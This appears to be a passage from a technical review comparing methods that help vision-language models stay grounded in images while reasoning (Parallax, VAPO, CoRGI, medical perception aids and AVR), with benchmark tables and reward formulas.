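Reasoning on every question corrected 131 errors but did far more harm than good. Parallax kept nearly all the corrections and avoided nearly all the harm. Part of its advantage over always reasoning may come simply from discarding answers with an unusable format.

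The image explains only a small part of Parallax's gain, although Wang and colleagues describe the selector as verifying answers against it. Parallax improved on direct answering by 4.76 points with the image and 3.60 without it. Moving the note to the other answer removed almost all corrections, so the selector depends heavily on which answer is marked as coming from reasoning. It has probably learned what kinds of answer reasoning tends to get right on these charts. The image mainly helps the selector avoid replacing correct direct answers with wrong ones, which happened 37 times without the image and 6 times with it.

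The draft wasn't needed in the comparison, and including it can mislead the selector. When the researchers gave the selector a draft from a different question, corrections fell from 122 to 53.

Without further training, the same selector raised Qwen3.5's direct accuracy on the template questions in StateLens by more than 25 points, to 91.27%. This was slightly higher than when the model read the chart and solved the problem in two separate calls. The selector also worked with another model's answers, raising Molmo2's accuracy on the original ChartQA from 58.00% to 79.96%, compared with 79.20% for a selector trained on Molmo2's own answers. All of these tests used charts.

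### Asking about the image during training

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* proposes a training method called VAPO to remedy visual forgetting. VAPO rewards the model for correctly judging simple statements about the image partway through its reasoning, a task the paper uses earlier as a test.

GPT-5 again writes the statements, half of them true and half false. One might state, for instance, that a bus is standing on a black trailer. The training program cuts the model's reasoning at 20 random points, adds one statement at each point, and has the model answer yes or no. If $s_k$ is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, at position $a_k$ in a chain of $T$ tokens, the perception reward is

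$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp(1.5\, a_k / T).$$

A judgment at the very end therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] \cdot R_{\text{perc}}.$$

The model gets the perception reward only if its final answer is right. Otherwise, it could get a high reward by writing so little that the image's influence on its words doesn't fade.

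The fairest comparison is with the same model trained on the same questions without the perception reward. Averaged over ten benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.3% before training, 51.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 55.9% after VAPO. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the averages over six of these benchmarks were 61.8%, 64.9% and 68.8%. In a small test on questions about several images, VAPO scored 61.2% and ordinary training scored 58.7%.

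*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* presents VAPO as especially effective on tasks that depend on visual detail, based on comparisons with other teams' models. Compared with the team's own baseline, VAPO improved more on the six mathematics and logic benchmarks (5.0 points) than on the four general ones (3.5 points).

Several controls suggest that the reward itself helps. Using the same statements as additional training questions raised the average by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.0 points when they served as tests during reasoning. Statements that the model could judge from general knowledge, or from its reasoning about the question, also helped less. Rewarding the model for attending to the image had almost no effect, which fits the earlier evidence that attention is a poor guide to what a model uses.

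It's less clear that VAPO works by preventing forgetting. In runs on a smaller training set, ordinary training scored 49.0%, training with tests in only the first 60% of the chain scored 51.8%, and training with tests in only the last 60% scored 52.4%. If late forgetting were the main problem, early tests should have helped much less than late ones. The reward also concerns statements that another model wrote, so it doesn't directly teach a model to check its own. An image-swap test before and after training would show whether VAPO reduces text lock-in.

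### Checking each step against a region

A system can also check the finished reasoning one step at a time. *CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2026) does this with existing parts. A VLM writes its reasoning, and a small classifier estimates how much each step needs visual evidence. For steps that need it, Grounding DINO, an open model that finds objects from a text description, picks out the relevant region. The VLM then describes that region, given the text of the step. Finally, the VLM answers the question using its original reasoning and the new evidence.

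Accuracy in percent was:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: direct | Reasoning | CoRGI | Gemma-3-12B: direct | Reasoning | CoRGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCR (commonsense about scenes) | 63.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 55.9 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| ScienceQA | 81.2 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 75.1 | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| MMMU | 46.6 | 47.3 | 48.7 | 44.5 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| MathVista | 61.3 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| HallusionBench | 60.3 | 57.2 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 58.4 | 59.3 |

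CoRGI did best in every row, and also with LLaVA-1.6-7B, but some margins are tiny. With Qwen2.5-VL, it beat direct answering by an average of 1.2 points. The researchers tested the effect of choosing a region on three benchmarks. When the VLM described the whole image instead, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on VCR, but only 0.3 on MMMU and 0.1 on ScienceQA. Since CoRGI makes several extra calls, a useful comparison would use the same number of calls to generate additional answers and take a vote among them.

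A false step could also influence the description that is supposed to test it, because the VLM reads the step before describing the region. However, leaving the step out made results worse, probably because the descriptions became less relevant. CoRGI doesn't rewrite the reasoning, so any errors stay in the final prompt. Yi and Shang note that accurate evidence may not correct a chain that has gone in the wrong direction.

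### When the model misreads the image again

A second look helps only if the model can read what it's looking at. Medical images are a hard case because the relevant signs can be faint and need specialist knowledge. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on five medical benchmarks. All seven models did worse on average when they reasoned:

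| Model | Direct (%) | Reasoning (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-fast | 58.4 | 57.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4 | 59.1 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 | 46.2 | −4.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2 | 58.2 | −5.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.1 | 67.0 | −5.1 |
| Lingshu-7B | 70.4 | 61.9 | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 76.4 | 62.1 | −14.3 |

The last two, both specialised medical models, lost the most. The direct prompt asked for a single word or phrase, which may suit their training and the scoring better than a long answer.

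To find out whether poor reading caused the losses, the team gave four models help from outside. Perception anchoring adds the coordinates of the relevant region to the prompt. Description grounding adds a description from an expert-level model. Only one of the benchmarks, SLAKE, came with region boxes, so the test of both together was limited to it. Accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Direct with both aids | Reasoning with both aids |
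|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91 | 66.16 | 84.35 | 84.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99 | 68.71 | 85.11 | 85.29 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00 | 75.77 | 85.57 | 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37 | 63.24 | 88.50 | 77.85 |

The aids recovered the whole loss from reasoning in three models, which supports the view that these models had misread the images. Incorrect boxes and descriptions made reasoning worse. Wu and colleagues say that the aids let reasoning recover its advantage, but it finished only 0.1 to 0.2 points ahead of answering without reasoning. For Hulu-Med, reasoning stayed 10.65 points behind even with both aids, so misreading the images can't fully explain that model's loss.

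These aids, like the true relations that Zhang wrote into the models' reasoning, show what a model can do with correct information. In a hospital, a radiologist's report might supply similar information. Otherwise, another system has to find the region and describe it correctly, which is the difficult part of the task.

### Deciding when to write

Some questions need no written reasoning, so there is no reasoning to check against the image. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026) sampled 1,000 questions and found that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could answer 36.7% of them correctly without the reasoning stage, and 32.1% with neither a description nor reasoning.

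Their method, AVR, trains a model to choose among three formats. It can write a description, reasoning and an answer, or a description and an answer, or only the answer. The model first learns all three formats from 11,000 examples. Reinforcement learning on 44,000 questions then rewards it for choosing a short format that still gives the right answer. The main part of the reward for format $k$ is

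$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + f_k & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ -f_k & \text{if it is wrong,} \end{cases}$$

where the bonus $f_k$ is largest for the direct answer and smallest for the full format. Other terms penalise long outputs and, early in training, encourage the model to try all three formats.

The bonus is added when the answer is correct and subtracted when it is wrong. If format $k$ gives a correct answer with probability $p_k$, its expected reward is $p_k(1 + 2f_k) - f_k$. For illustration, suppose $f$ is 0 for the full format and 0.2 for a direct answer. If full reasoning would be right 90% of the time, the direct answer earns more once it is right at least 79% of the time. If full reasoning would be right only 30% of the time, the direct answer has to be right at least 36% of the time. The reward therefore favors brevity over some accuracy on easy questions and discourages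 quick guesses on hard ones.

For the 4B model, accuracy in percent was as follows, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Benchmark | Thinking version | Ordinary version | AVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text) | 81.3 (477) | 84.8 (45) | 85.6 (59) |
| MMMU | 58.3 (1,332) | 49.1 (833) | 59.8 (129) |
| MathVista | 45.8 (1,724) | 37.9 (878) | 43.1 (489) |

Across seven benchmarks and three model sizes, AVR used 60–93% fewer tokens than the thinking versions, and its accuracy ranged from 2.7 points lower to 6.6 points higher. On OCRBench, the ordinary version was already brief and nearly as accurate, so most of the saving there came from not using the thinking version. The baselines look low. Huang and colleagues measured 51.3% on MathVista for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, while *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* reports 62.3% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Differences in scoring or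 output limits could affect the comparison between formats.

AVR chooses a format as it starts to write, and the early-stopping detector described earlier ends reasoning already under way, but neither checks whether a description is true.

### Costs and range of tests

| Method | Cost per question in use | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 2.5–5 times the tokens of ordinary reasoning, plus 8–25 probability readings | Spatial questions |
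| Fine-tuning pilot | Same as ordinary reasoning | Spatial questions |
| Parallax | Two answers, then two short comparisons on 27.7% of questions | Charts |
| VAPO | One answer, with about 284 tokens of reasoning | Mathematics, logic, general questions, several images |
| CoRGI | Reasoning, a description for each checked step, then an answer | Commonsense, science, college subjects, mathematics, visual illusions |
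| Boxes and descriptions | One answer, plus the work of producing the aids | Both aids on one medical benchmark |
| AVR | One answer, with 33–647 tokens on average | Reading text, mathematics, general questions |

Of the entries in the table, only VAPO, CoRGI and AVR have results from several task families. Those results are accuracy scores, which can rise even if the model doesn't check the image any more than before. The direct evidence that a model looks back at the image after writing comes from the image-swap tests, which cover only spatial questions.

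Parallax takes little compute because its drafts are short. It averaged 76.6 tokens per question on ChartQA, while the step-by-step prompt used about three times as many and the thinking mode about 13 times as many. Its two answers don't depend on each other, so a system could produce them at the same time. CoRGI has to finish the reasoning before it can check the steps, and finish the checks before it can answer.
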